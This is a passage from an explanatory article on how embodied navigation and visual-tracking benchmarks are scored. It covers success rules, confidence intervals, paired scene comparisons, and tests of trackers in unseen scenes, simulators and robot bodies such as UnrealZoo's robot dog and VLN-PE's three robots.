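The same tracker can have very different success rates on two benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list EVT, an older tracker, at 95% on Gym-UnrealCV's single-target task, which uses the 500-step rule, and at 24.4% on EVT-Bench's. The scenes, people and other conditions also differ, so the success rule can't explain the whole gap. TrackVLA beats EVT on both benchmarks, but comparing its 85% on EVT-Bench with EVT's 95% on Gym-UnrealCV could wrongly suggest that EVT is better.

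### Success without following the instructions

Each type of step in an OmniNavBench instruction has its own completion rule. For a place described in words, the agent must enter the right area and come within 3 m of a landmark. For an object, it must come within 1 m, and for a set of coordinates, within 0.36 m. For following a person, it must be 1 to 3 m away and facing within 60 degrees of the person when that person stops.

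The headline success rate requires only that the agent stop within 2 m of the final goal, and uses none of these rules. Sun and colleagues give this definition in their appendix, though one of their tables describes the rate as the share of "fully successful" episodes. Their best result, 8.74%, came from OmniNav, another group's navigation model, on the four-legged robot. OmniNav scored 1.94% on the separate measure for strictly completed steps.

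These figures match totals of 9 and 2 across 103 episodes. Sun and colleagues define the stricter measure as the average share of steps completed, so an episode with every step done adds 1 to the total. A total of 2 allows at most two such episodes, so at least seven of the nine "successes" must have missed a step.

Some of those misses may have been minor. An agent that finishes 1.5 m from the last object meets the 2 m limit for overall success but misses the 1 m limit for the step itself. Others could be serious. An agent told to follow a woman to the lift and then find the printer still succeeds overall if it ignores her and goes straight to the printer. The published averages don't show how many cases of each kind there were. Requiring every step as well as the correct final position would remove the ambiguity.

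A third OmniNavBench score, sub-goal completion, gives partial credit and has the opposite bias. OmniNav scores 35.30% on it in the same test. For most steps, the credit is the required distance divided by the agent's closest distance to the target, capped at 1. An agent that must come within 1 m of an object but never gets nearer than 4 m still earns 25%. One that stands still 5 m from target coordinates earns 7%. So 35.30% doesn't mean that OmniNav completed about a third of its steps, and the score would be easier to interpret alongside that of an agent that never moves.

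### The uncertainty from a limited number of episodes

A policy that succeeds in 35 of 50 episodes has a measured success rate of 70%, but another 50 episodes drawn the same way would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the policy's true success rate.

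For a rate of 70% over 50 episodes, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 0.065. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.127, so the simplest 95% interval runs from about 57% to 83%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%, gives 56% to 81%. Halving the width takes about four times as many episodes.

A comparison of two policies is less certain than either score alone. If each policy runs 50 separate episodes and succeeds in roughly 70% of them, their scores must differ by about 18 percentage points for the confidence interval of the difference to exclude zero. OmniNav has the best result on OmniNavBench, with 9 successes in 103 episodes. The interval for that result is roughly 5% to 16%, so the true success rate could plausibly be about half or nearly twice the measured 9%.

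Even a perfect score is uncertain. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* reports two success rates of 1.00 over 100 episodes in Gym-UnrealCV, but the Wilson interval for such a score goes down to about 96%. At 96%, a robot that makes a thousand trips a day would fail about 40 times a day. In ten of UnrealZoo's own scenes, the same model averages 93.0% and reaches 100% in only one.

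### Scenes, bodies and training runs

All these intervals assume that episodes are independent, which is rarely true within one scene. Fifty episodes in the same factory share its lighting, its narrow aisles and any crate that traps the agent. Episodes in UnrealZoo's navigation task share even more, because the target object and its location stay the same and only the starting point changes.

A standard correction converts the number of episodes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

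effective episodes = total episodes / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of episodes per scene and r is the correlation between the results of two episodes in the same scene. With ten scenes, 50 episodes in each and a correlation of 0.1, the 500 episodes give about as much information as 85 independent ones. Running more episodes in the same ten scenes could never raise that number above 100, but adding ten new scenes with 50 episodes each would double it to about 170.

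In UnrealZoo's 16-scene tracking test, treating all 800 episodes as independent gives the policy trained in the most scenes a margin of error on its success rate of about 3 percentage points either way. Treating each scene's success rate as a single observation gives about 6. The wider margin is the right one for predicting results in further scenes of the same kind. The narrower margin is rarely the one needed, because it applies only to more episodes in the same 16 scenes.

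The same reasoning applies to bodies. A thousand episodes with one robot dog can show precisely how a policy performs with that robot, but they provide only one observation of how it performs with new bodies, which is too few to calculate a margin of error. A claim about unseen bodies in general requires tests on several unseen bodies, preferably with different heights, speeds and ways of moving.

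The number of training runs matters when researchers claim that a training method, rather than one finished policy, generalises better. Training usually starts from random settings and involves random choices, so repeating it produces a different policy. Suppose three runs of one method produce policies with success rates of 62%, 70% and 78%. The average is 70%, but with only three runs, the 95% interval is about 50% to 90%. Testing each policy on thousands more episodes would barely narrow that interval.

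Scores can differ between laboratories even when each test has many episodes. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* lists an EVT-Bench success rate of 64.8% for a tracker called OpenTrackVLA, next to the 47.2% that the paper's researchers got when they tried to reproduce the result. Each single-target test has 1,405 episodes, so chance in the episodes should account for a difference of no more than about 4 points, but the gap is nearly 18. Something else must have changed, perhaps the model files or the software settings, and a confidence interval calculated from the episodes would not have accounted for it.

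### Comparing two policies scene by scene

Some scenes are hard for every policy. If two policies run in different scenes, the one with the easier scenes has an advantage. Even if they run in the same scenes, the variation in difficulty can hide a small improvement. A paired comparison removes most of this variation. Researchers run both policies in the same scenes, subtract one success rate from the other in each scene, and analyse only the differences.

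The ten UnrealZoo scenes in *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* make a good example. The new tracker is an extended version of a smaller system, its backbone, and the closest competitor is an earlier model called BWM. The success rates, in per cent, are:

| Scene | New tracker | Backbone | BWM | New minus backbone | New minus BWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract room | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
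| Suburb | 89 | 64 | 88 | +25 | +1 |
| Supermarket | 89 | 63 | 87 | +26 | +2 |
| Parking lot | 93 | 93 | 94 | 0 | −1 |
| Old factory | 91 | 80 | 91 | +11 | 0 |
| Container yard | 99 | 97 | 100 | +2 | −1 |
| Desert ruins | 93 | 90 | 91 | +3 | +2 |
| Brass garden | 91 | 73 | 90 | +18 | +1 |
| Old town | 96 | 89 | 97 | +7 | −1 |
| Roof city | 89 | 84 | 88 | +5 | +1 |
| Average | 93.0 | 83.3 | 92.6 | +9.7 | +0.4 |

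The margin of error is the standard deviation of the ten differences, divided by √10 and multiplied by 2.26, the value from Student's t-distribution for ten observations. For the backbone, the standard deviation is 10.0 points and the margin is 7.1, so the improvement is between about 3 and 17 points. The improvement is very probably real, but its size is uncertain because most of it comes from three scenes.

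For BWM, the differences are tiny and the margin is 0.8 points. The interval runs from −0.4 to +1.2, so there is no good evidence that the new tracker succeeds more often, and any average advantage in scenes like these is probably small. Without pairing, the margin would have been about 4 points, too wide to rule out a much larger difference in either direction.

This calculation treats the ten scenes as a sample of similar scenes, although researchers chose them. It also works poorly for scores near 100%, as in the abstract room, because the policy can't improve further. Making the same scenes harder, for example by adding distractors, would be more informative than running extra episodes at the current difficulty.

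Researchers can pair results by individual episode if the simulator can reproduce episodes, as OmniNavBench's can. They should still average the paired differences within each scene before calculating the margin of error, because 50 matched episodes in one factory still cover only one scene. To compare training methods, they would also need to train several policies with each method and test them all in the same scenes.

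## Testing in unseen scenes

UnrealZoo's main experiment on scenes tests whether training a tracker in more scenes improves its performance in unfamiliar ones. Zhong and colleagues trained three tracking policies on recordings from one, two and eight scenes respectively, then ran each policy for 50 episodes in every one of 16 other scenes, for a total of 2,400 episodes.

### One, two or eight training scenes

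Each training set has 100,000 steps, equivalent to 200 full-length episodes. The one-scene set comes from the abstract room with patterned shapes. The two-scene set comes half from that room and half from a supermarket. The eight-scene set has 12,500 steps from each of those two scenes and from a container yard, a stadium, a desert, a beach wedding and two gardens. A program steered the tracker during recording using the target's true position, with errors of various sizes deliberately added so that the policies learned from both poor and good tracking.

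The policies learned offline, which means from the recordings alone, without trying out actions in the simulator. The method, conservative Q-learning, trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The policy then learns to choose actions with high estimates. The trouble is that the recordings cover only some of the possible actions. If the network overestimates an action that never appears in them, no data correct the mistake, and the policy learns to choose that action. Conservative Q-learning therefore adds a penalty at each recorded step:

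penalty = log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)

Here Σ sums over the possible actions. Suppose the estimates for turning left, going straight and turning right are 2, 2 and 5, and the recorded action was to go straight. The penalty is 3.1, mostly because of the estimate of 5 for turning right, which the recording doesn't support. If that estimate fell to 1, the penalty would be 0.9. Training pushes such estimates down, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings. The choice of training scenes therefore also matters, because the policy has little data for situations that the recordings lack.

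The scene-by-scene results in *Supplement Material for UnrealZoo* give these averages, with success rates in per cent:

| Test scenes | 1 training scene | 2 training scenes | 8 training scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor (bunker, storehouse, cave, underground car park) | 60.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| Wild (desert ruins, Greek island, snow, open landscape) | 55.0 | 64.0 | 76.0 |
| Palace (Western garden, terrain, Gothic and science-fiction maps) | 51.0 | 53.5 | 65.5 |
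| Modern (suburb, city centre, factory, Venice) | 69.0 | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Success rate, all 16 | 58.8 | 64.0 | 70.5 |
| Average return, all 16 | 225 | 265 | 242 |
| Average episode length, all 16 (steps) | 407 | 424 | 443 |

Success rises each time the training set gains scenes, but return is highest for the policy trained on two. The eight-scene policy lasts longer than the two-scene policy (443 steps against 424) but earns less reward per step (0.55 against 0.63), apparently because it keeps the target in view for longer but at a worse distance or angle. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user cares more about not losing the target or about following it at the right distance and angle.

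Zhong and colleagues write that tracking improved in all four categories as the training scenes became more varied. Success rates did rise in all four, but indoors, increasing the number of training scenes from two to eight added one successful episode in 200. With the same increase, average return fell in three of the four categories, including from 256 to 199 indoors.

When results are paired by scene, the eight-scene policy beats the one-scene policy by 11.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 17, so that improvement looks solid for scenes like these. Its lead over the two-scene policy is 6.5 points, with an interval of 0.6 to 12.4. Half of that lead comes from two of the 16 scenes, the Western garden (up 28 points) and the open landscape (up 26). Without them, the average gain is 3.6 points and the interval includes zero. The eight-scene policy's return is lower than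 the two-scene policy's by an average of 23. This difference is also uncertain, with an interval from a fall of 48 to a rise of 2, although return was lower in 13 of the 16 scenes.

### What else changed between the policies

These intervals don't cover variation between training runs, and Zhong and colleagues don't report how many runs they made with each training set. If they made only one run with each, a lucky run could account for much of a 6.5-point lead.

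The training sets also differed in more than the number of scenes. The one-scene set had only an abstract room, and the two-scene set added a supermarket, the first realistic scene. The trackers received object masks instead of colour images, so the supermarket's textures probably mattered little, but the policy could have learned something about obstacles from the aisles and shelves that it did not learn from the abstract room.

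The total stayed at 100,000 steps when the training set grew from two scenes to eight, so the supermarket's share fell from 50,000 steps to 12,500. Judging by their names, the six added scenes are mostly outdoors. The eight-scene policy therefore had much less indoor training, which may explain why its indoor success barely changed while its success in wild scenes rose by 12 points. The largest gain was in a garden, and the training set included two other gardens. Similarity between training and test scenes can't be the whole explanation, though, because adding a desert to the training set left success in the desert ruins at 70%.

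A better test would draw several different sets of eight scenes at random and train several policies on each. If the policies from different sets varied widely, the choice of scenes would matter as much as the number. A second version could keep 50,000 steps per scene as scenes were added, to show whether too little training in each scene had hurt the eight-scene policy.

The 100,000-step limit is small. In *Hierarchical Instruction-aware Embodied Visual Tracking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a tracker called HIEVT on 10 million steps, 100 times as many, all from the abstract room, whose lighting, textures and obstacles the software can vary. It averaged 73% in nine new photo-realistic scenes. This isn't directly comparable with the 59% for Zhong and colleagues' one-scene policy, because the test scenes were different and the task included changing instructions. Still, a tracker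 trained on that much data from one highly variable room can evidently generalise well to new scenes.

### Unfamiliar scenes or harder scenes

Zhong and colleagues' scene experiment has no scores from the training scenes, so it can't show how much success drops in a new place. The closest comparison comes from their separate test of reaction time, in which the policy trained in one scene succeeded in 74% of episodes in its training room at the simulator's default timing. The drop to 59% elsewhere seems to come from unfamiliarity, but the abstract training room may also be an easier place to follow someone.

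One way to separate the two is to include a tracker that trained in none of the scenes. The tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues and the later ones in *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* use the same ten UnrealZoo scenes, including the abstract room. In per cent, the success rates are:

| Tracker | Abstract room | Average of the nine other scenes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
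| HIEVT, trained in the abstract room | 100 | 73 | 27 |
| Older reinforcement-learning tracker, adapted by Wu, Chen and colleagues | 36 | 33 | 3 |
| OpenTrackVLA | 89 | 61 | 28 |
| Motion-conditioned tracker | 100 | 92 | 8 |

HIEVT's drop of 27 points is close to the 28-point drop of OpenTrackVLA, which presumably never trained in the abstract room. Much of HIEVT's loss could therefore be due to the other scenes being harder, rather than to a failure to generalise. The comparison is rough, since the trackers differ in many ways and scores are capped at 100%, which can hide how much better a tracker is in the easy room.

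A small drop can be misleading too. The older tracker loses only 3 points, but it was already failing in nearly two-thirds of episodes in the easy room. When choosing a tracker, success in the new scenes matters more than the size of the drop, which is mainly useful for working out what to fix.

### Adding a crowd

Zhong and colleagues also tested their three policies among 4, 8 or 10 distractors walking about at random. They used four of the 16 scenes: the storehouse, the desert ruins, the terrain map and the suburb. The averages from the supplement, in per cent, are:

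| Distractors | 1 training scene | 2 training scenes | 8 training scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 66.5 |
| 4 | 50.5 | 59.3 | 68.3 |
| 8 | 39.8 | 49.8 | 56.3 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 56.0 |

The two-scene policy does slightly better than the eight-scene policy in empty scenes, but the eight-scene policy leads by 11 points with 10 distractors. This is some of the better evidence for varied training, because the lead appears at all three crowd sizes, though it comes from only four scenes and the same trained policies. The eight-scene policy has less of an advantage in return, where the two are almost level at 8 and 10 distractors.

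The figures in the row for empty scenes differ between Zhong and colleagues' main paper and its supplement. The paper gives the eight-scene policy a success rate of 76% in these four scenes without distractors, but the supplement's individual scene results average 66.5%. The average return is 321 in the paper and 220 in the supplement, and the average episode length is 468 steps in the paper and 439 in the supplement. The appendix to the preprint repeats the supplement's figures, so this isn't a slip in a single copy. For 4 and 10 distractors, the paper's averages match the supplement's.

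The supplement's figures for empty scenes are also odd. On the terrain map, the eight-scene policy succeeded in 56% of episodes when it was alone with its target and in 77% when four other people were walking around. Random pedestrians should not make tracking easier, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Fifty episodes can't produce a rate of exactly 77%, so at least some of the crowd tests must have used a different number of episodes. Other settings may have differed too, but neither document explains the gap.

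The estimated effect of crowds depends on which figure is used. Ten distractors lower the eight-scene policy's result by 20 points if it started at 76%, but by only about 10 if it started at 66.5%. Comparing policies within the rows for crowded scenes is safer because it doesn't depend on the disputed figure.

Three other methods did much worse in the same four scenes. The success rate of a simple control rule, designed to keep the target's outline in a fixed part of the image, fell from 34% without distractors to 14% with ten. GPT-4o's fell from 28% to 10%. OpenVLA, a model designed for robot arms, fell from 10% to zero. Zhong and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the same eight-scene recordings as the best tracker, so varied scenes alone don't produce a good tracker. They observed that OpenVLA tracked well at short range but lost accuracy as errors built up, and that both OpenVLA and GPT-4o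 often followed the wrong person.

### Navigation in a familiar scene

UnrealZoo's navigation experiment uses two awkward maps. The rooftop has several levels connected by stairs, with large pipes across the ground. The factory, which the main paper calls the Industrial Area, has narrow paths between boxes that an agent may need to jump over or crouch under. The results are:

| Agent | Rooftop: success | Rooftop: SPL | Factory: success | Factory: SPL |
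|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 32% | 0.10 | 52% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.00 | 20% | 0.08 |
| People | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 0.98 |

Zhong and colleagues trained and tested one reinforcement-learning agent on the rooftop and another in the factory. Their scores therefore don't measure generalisation, although they appear alongside the tests in unseen scenes. Since the target never moves, an agent could in principle have memorised good routes to it. The low scores show how difficult the maps are to learn, even when an agent trains on the same map where it is tested.

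The agents and people also had different amounts of preparation. The learned agent was tested on a map it had trained on, and the volunteers had already looked around, but GPT-4o had no training on either map. Training the learned agent on the rooftop and testing it in the factory would measure generalisation. Even moving the target within the same map would test whether the agent had learned more than the way to one object.

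GPT-4o is also too old for its failure on the rooftop to reveal much about current models. Later tracking results show that success depends heavily on how a system uses the model. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* reports success rates of 16%, 30% and 32% when GPT-4o controls the tracker directly in UnrealZoo's supermarket, car park and old factory. A system that uses GPT-4o as an assistant reaches 94%, 88% and 92% in the same scenes. Those tests involve following a person rather than climbing over pipes, so they don't show that a similar system would succeed on the rooftop.

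### Moving to another group's simulator

The 16 test scenes in UnrealZoo's tracking experiment are new to the policies, but they share a game engine, a set of characters and a control scheme with the training scenes. A stricter test is to run the policies in a simulator that someone else built. *Supplement Material for UnrealZoo* reports a small test of this kind in ThreeDWorld, which uses the Unity game engine, with a robot as the target. The policy trained on one scene succeeded in 65% of episodes, and the one trained on eight succeeded in 80%.

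The episode lengths in that test imply that when the eight-scene policy failed, it did so after about 465 of the 500 steps on average, compared with about 150 for the one-scene policy. That is a bigger difference than the success rates alone suggest. But the test covered only one suburban map, and Zhong and colleagues didn't run the two-scene policy, so it can't settle whether eight scenes are better than two.

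Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained TrackVLA in Habitat on EVT-Bench, which contains scanned buildings and 100 computer-generated human characters. The benchmark has 703 scenes for training and 101 for testing, with no scene or character in both. TrackVLA was tested in unseen scenes on three tasks of increasing difficulty. It succeeded in 85.1% of episodes in the single-target task, where an instruction such as "follow the man" is enough to identify the target. It succeeded in 57.6% in the distracted task, where the agent must pick out someone from a detailed description of their clothes and appearance, and in 50.2% in the ambiguity task, where several people look identical and the agent must follow the first one it saw.

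Wang, Zhang and colleagues then tested it in Gym-UnrealCV without further training. This changed the game engine, the scenery, the characters and the success rule all at once. The table compares its single-target success rates, in per cent, with those of two older trackers, SARL and EVT. SARL is Luo and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tracker, and EVT, like UnrealZoo's trackers, learned offline from recordings.

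| Scene | SARL | EVT | TrackVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple room | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parking lot | 22 | 92 | 100 |
| City | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Urban road | 48 | 96 | 100 |
| Snow village | 31 | 87 | 100 |
| Average | 57 | 95 | 100 |

Even the older trackers all performed perfectly in the simple room, so results there did not help researchers compare them. The car park, with its poor light and obstructed views, and the snow village, with its uneven ground and strong backlighting, used to be much more useful tests, but TrackVLA now succeeds in every episode in both.

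Gym-UnrealCV's "unseen objects" test replaces the human target with a horse, dog, sheep or pig. TrackVLA follows all four in every episode, which is good evidence that it can follow a new kind of target. The test uses only the simple room, so it provides almost no evidence of how TrackVLA performs in new scenes. Other trackers handle the change of target less well. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* lists OpenTrackVLA at 82% on the ordinary single-target test and 35% on the animals.

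"Unseen" also has a weaker meaning for models like TrackVLA than for UnrealZoo's small trackers. TrackVLA uses a pretrained image encoder and language model, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues supplemented its tracking data with 855,000 examples of recognising people and describing videos. TrackVLA had never followed a pig, but its components had probably learned what pigs look like. Success in an unseen scene can therefore come from the earlier training on images as well as from varied tracking practice.

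A high score after a change of simulator may mean only that the second benchmark is easier. Gym-UnrealCV's distractor test and EVT-Bench's ambiguity task both require the agent to follow the first person it saw among identical people. TrackVLA succeeds in 91% of episodes in Gym-UnrealCV but 50.2% in EVT-Bench, where it had trained. The motion-conditioned tracker also does better in Gym-UnrealCV, with 84% against 55.4%. Gym-UnrealCV uses only two or four distractors, while EVT-Bench routes people across the target's path, and the two benchmarks define success differently.

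### Which tracking tests still have room

*Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking*, from November 2026, compares its tracker with many recent ones. They include TrackVLA++, a successor to TrackVLA with longer memory, and VLingNav, another tracker built on a large pretrained model. The best success rates it lists are:

| Test | Best success rate | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Gym-UnrealCV, single target | 100% | TrackVLA, TrackVLA++, BWM and the motion-conditioned tracker |
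| Gym-UnrealCV, unseen animals | 100% | The same four |
| UnrealZoo, ten scenes | 93.0% | Motion-conditioned tracker |
| Gym-UnrealCV, distractors | 92% | TrackVLA++ |
| EVT-Bench, single target | 88.4% | VLingNav |
| EVT-Bench, distracted | 67.6% | VLingNav |
| EVT-Bench, ambiguity | 55.4% | Motion-conditioned tracker |

The leading trackers now do nearly as well in the ten UnrealZoo scenes as in the first two tests. The paper labels its Gym-UnrealCV results zero-shot but not its UnrealZoo results, so it is less clear that the 93.0% measures transfer.

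EVT-Bench's single-target task is harder to interpret. Six trackers score between 85.0% and 88.4%, and a gap of about 2.5 points between any two could be due to chance. Scores may have levelled off, but about one episode in eight still fails. Someone would have to examine those failures to learn whether the trackers are losing people or finishing slightly outside the required range.

The distracted and ambiguity tasks clearly have room for improvement, and they favour different trackers. The motion-conditioned tracker leads on ambiguity but is 26 points behind VLingNav on the distracted task. The paper suggests that larger models understand the detailed descriptions better, which would make the gap partly a language problem. A researcher studying unfamiliar scenery could therefore get a clearer answer from crowded UnrealZoo scenes, where the target is the person the agent was already following.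 The November 2026 comparison doesn't include the ten-distractor scenes in which Zhong and colleagues' best policy reached 56%.

### Training in one simulator and navigating in another

*Image2Sim* applies the same idea to route instructions. Its system turns collections of images and videos into places where a virtual agent can move. It first converts photographs and their depth measurements into coloured blobs similar to those in Gaussian splatting, but does so in one pass, without the long fitting process that ordinary splatting needs for each scene. A second model generates a full panorama from the blobs and fills in whatever the photographs missed. The system also divides the space into small cubes, marks which ones the agent can enter, plans routes through them, and uses a vision-language model to write an instruction for each route.

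This produced nearly 20,000 scenes and more than 10 million training samples. Image2Nav, a navigation model built on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, first learned to copy recorded routes. It then practised in the generated scenes while a planner supplied the correct action at each step, including after the model's own mistakes. All training took place in Image2Sim, and testing in Habitat.

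The three test benchmarks are R2R-CE, which is the version of Room-to-Room that Krantz and colleagues moved into Habitat, RxR-CE, which has multilingual instructions, and REVERIE-CE, which asks for an object somewhere else in the building. Success rates in unseen buildings, in per cent, are:

| Benchmark | Best listed model trained in Habitat | Image2Nav, standard camera | Image2Nav, wide camera |
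|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE | 64.3 | 66.3 | 70.3 |
| RxR-CE | 67.0 | 65.1 | 70.7 |
| REVERIE-CE | 47.5 | 49.1 | 53.7 |

Image2Nav clearly works in Habitat, a simulator it never trained in. With the standard 90-degree camera, it leads models that trained there by about 2 points on two benchmarks and trails them by about 2 on the third. With the wide camera, it leads on all three, but part of that lead comes from seeing more of the room. The paper presents Image2Nav as better than the Habitat-trained models, but "roughly level" would be fairer, and that is still impressive after a change of simulator.

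None of these comparisons isolates the effect of changing simulators, because Image2Nav and its competitors use different underlying models and training data. The paper doesn't report how Image2Nav scores when trained on the same routes in Habitat. A score of 75% for that version would mean that switching to Image2Sim lowers performance, while 60% would mean that Image2Sim's pictures are better training material than Habitat's own.

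The training and test settings also have much in common, even though they use separate simulators. Image2Sim's sources include training buildings from Matterport3D, and R2R-CE's test buildings come from the same collection. The image generator also learned partly from Matterport3D panoramas. Image2Nav's training data include the human-written Room-to-Room instructions. Image2Sim, like Habitat, lets an agent slide along obstacles. The test buildings are new, but they are of the same kind as the training buildings, and the instructions are in the same style. Moving from these homes to UnrealZoo's factories and castles would be a much bigger change.

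The paper also tests the effect of more training data, starting with the human-written instructions from Room-to-Room and RxR and adding generated samples until the total reaches 10 million. Success on R2R-CE rises from 46.1% to 66.3%, and SPL from 0.41 to 0.62. The paper attributes part of the gain to the larger number of scenes. But scenes, routes, images and instructions all increased together, so the experiment can't show how much the new scenes contributed.

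UnrealZoo's experiment has the opposite weakness. It held the total amount of data constant, so adding scenes meant less practice in each one. A simple comparison could avoid both problems by training Image2Nav on 10 million samples from a few hundred scenes and again on 10 million from all 20,000, then repeating both runs with 1 million samples.

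## Testing with unseen bodies

A policy that moves from a human character to a robot dog gets a lower camera, a different outline and a different way of walking all at once. If its success rate drops, any of these changes could be the cause, and each needs a different fix. Training on images from a lower camera might help with the new viewpoint, but it won't stop the robot's legs from slipping.

### What changes with the body

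Camera height and angle determine what the policy sees. If a level camera is h metres above the ground and its view extends α degrees below the horizontal, the nearest visible patch of floor is h / tan α metres away. In Sun and colleagues' OmniNavBench, the camera is 1.36 m high on the walking humanoid and 0.22 m high on the four-legged robot. If both views extended 30 degrees downwards, the humanoid would first see the floor 2.4 m ahead and the four-legged robot 0.4 m ahead. The humanoid would see the top of a dining table, while the four-legged robot would see the table's legs and underside.

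A body's footprint is the floor area it takes up. A policy trained on a narrow body may drive a wide one into a door frame, and a low robot can pass under furniture that blocks a tall one. Some bodies can also jump, climb or step sideways, but a policy can't use these actions unless it can output them.

A body's dynamics are how it responds to forces, which depends on its mass, joints, motors and grip. The locomotion controller determines how well the body carries out the policy's commands. The same robot can stay upright with one controller and fall over with another, even if the navigation policy and camera are identical.

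Benchmarks that use the same robot can place its camera at different heights. The Unitree H1, a humanoid 1.8 m tall, appears in three of the benchmarks here. Pham and colleagues place its camera at 1.72 m. Sun and colleagues place it at 1.47 m when the robot stands and 1.36 m when it moves. Wang and colleagues used a camera height of 1.8 m when they adapted a policy to the H1. A result for the H1 in one benchmark may therefore not apply to the H1 in another.

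The table shows what changes in five tests. The last is from *X-Nav* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which trained one policy to control wheeled and four-legged robots of many shapes.

| Test | Camera | Size | Output of the policy | Dynamics and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnrealZoo's robot dog | Changes, by an unstated amount | Changes | Turning rate and speed | No physics; stored animations move both bodies |
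| VLN-PE | Changes | Changes | Same for all robots | Both change |
| HumanoidVLN | 1.11 to 1.72 m high | Changes, but routes have room for the largest robot | Same for all robots | Both change |
| OmniNavBench | 0.22 to 1.36 m high | Changes | Same for all robots | Both change, and so do the episodes |
| X-Nav | Policy receives distances instead of images | Changes | Speeds for wheeled robots, joint positions for legged ones | Dynamics change; the policy moves the legs itself |

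Each of these tests changes several things at once, so a drop in success cannot be attributed to one property of the body. VLN-PE includes a smaller experiment on camera height that comes closer to isolating a single property.

### From a human to a robot dog

Zhong and colleagues took the tracker that they had trained in eight scenes with a human body and ran it on a robot dog, with no further training. They used the same four scenes as in their crowd tests. They also ran the three other methods from those tests on both bodies, including the simple control rule, which is a PID controller. The success rates, in per cent, are:

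| Method and body | No distractors | 4 distractors | 10 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tracker, human | 76 | 68 | 56 |
| Trained tracker, robot dog | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| PID controller, human | 34 | 30 | 14 |
| PID controller, robot dog | 30 | 22 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, human | 28 | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, robot dog | 20 | 16 | 4 |

OpenVLA, the fourth method, succeeded in at most 10% of episodes with the human body, so it had little left to lose.

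The trained tracker loses 16, 20 and 16 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues treat this as a failure to generalise to a new body, but following someone may simply be harder for the dog, perhaps because people and obstacles block its view more often. The PID controller helps to separate the two explanations. It never trained on the human body, so any loss it shows with the dog's body should come mostly from the task getting harder.

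Averaged over the three crowd sizes, the trained tracker's success rate falls by 17 points and the PID controller's by 3. If a harder task lowers every method's success rate by the same number of points, it explains about a fifth of the tracker's drop. This may be too low, because the PID controller started at only 26% and could not fall as far. It lost 13% of its successes, and the same proportional loss would account for nearly 9 of the tracker's 17 points. On these assumptions, between a fifth and a half of the drop comes from a harder task and the rest from the unfamiliar body.

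This estimate is rough. The tracker lost 14 points more than the PID controller, with a margin of error of about 7 points if each success rate comes from 200 episodes. That margin may be too small, because it assumes the episodes are independent and they come from only four scenes. The tracker's score of 76% without distractors is also disputed. The supplement gives 66.5%, which would make the drop with the dog 6.5 points instead of 16. The crowded tests give firmer evidence of a loss.

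The PID controller is also an awkward baseline. Without distractors, its average return rose from 113 to 152 on the dog, while its average episode shortened from 298 steps to 245. It apparently kept the target at a better distance and angle but lost it sooner. Its settings may have suited one body better than the other, and Zhong and colleagues don't mention retuning them.

With ten distractors, the PID controller's episode lengths imply that its failed episodes lasted about 41 steps on average with the human and 26 with the dog. The usual 50-step rule can't have ended them that early, so the controller's 2-point improvement on the dog is weak evidence that it tracks the dog better.

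The experiment doesn't include a tracker trained on the dog, which would have been a much better comparison because it would show what a similar policy can achieve with that body. Zhong and colleagues also don't report the dog's camera height or speed limits, so another laboratory would struggle to work out which difference mattered most.

The test covers one new body out of UnrealZoo's 67. The robot dog was a fairly convenient choice, since it walks on the ground and can take the same kind of steering commands as a human character. A drone would need to control its altitude, which this tracker can't do. The result is a good reason to test more bodies, but one dog can't show how much a tracker's success typically drops with a new body.

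### One policy on three physical robots

In VLN-PE, Wang and colleagues ran one navigation model on three simulated robots: the H1 humanoid, the four-legged Unitree Aliengo and the wheeled Jetbot. The model, CMA, is a small neural network that uses attention to connect the words of an instruction with colour and depth images. It was originally trained in Habitat, and Wang and colleagues then trained other versions on data from the robots. The success rates below are percentages for the stair-free routes in unfamiliar buildings.

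| Training data | Humanoid | Four-legged | Wheeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | 16.0 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| The robot being tested | 18.8 | 17.0 | 12.0 |
| All three robots | 19.3 | 17.2 | 15.8 |
| Habitat and all three robots | 26.9 | 23.8 | 20.0 |

Only the first row tests unseen bodies. The Habitat-trained policy has a success rate of just 4.7% on the four-legged robot, whose camera is about 0.5 m high, compared with Habitat's default of 1.2 m. Training on the four-legged robot's own data raises success to 17.0%, close to the humanoid's 18.8%. The robot can evidently complete many more of these routes, so the Habitat-trained policy probably failed mainly because it had not been trained on this body.

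Training on the wheeled robot's own data raises its success by only 1 point, so an unfamiliar body can't be the main reason for its low score. Even after that training, it came close enough to the goal at some point in only 14.6% of episodes, compared with 32.4% for the four-legged robot, which often reaches the goal but doesn't stop there.

The first two rows also differ in the amount of training data. The Habitat version had about 175,000 more samples than the versions trained on a single robot. With as much data, the single-robot versions might have done better, so the wheeled robot could score above 12%, as the later rows suggest.

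#### Adjusting the camera height

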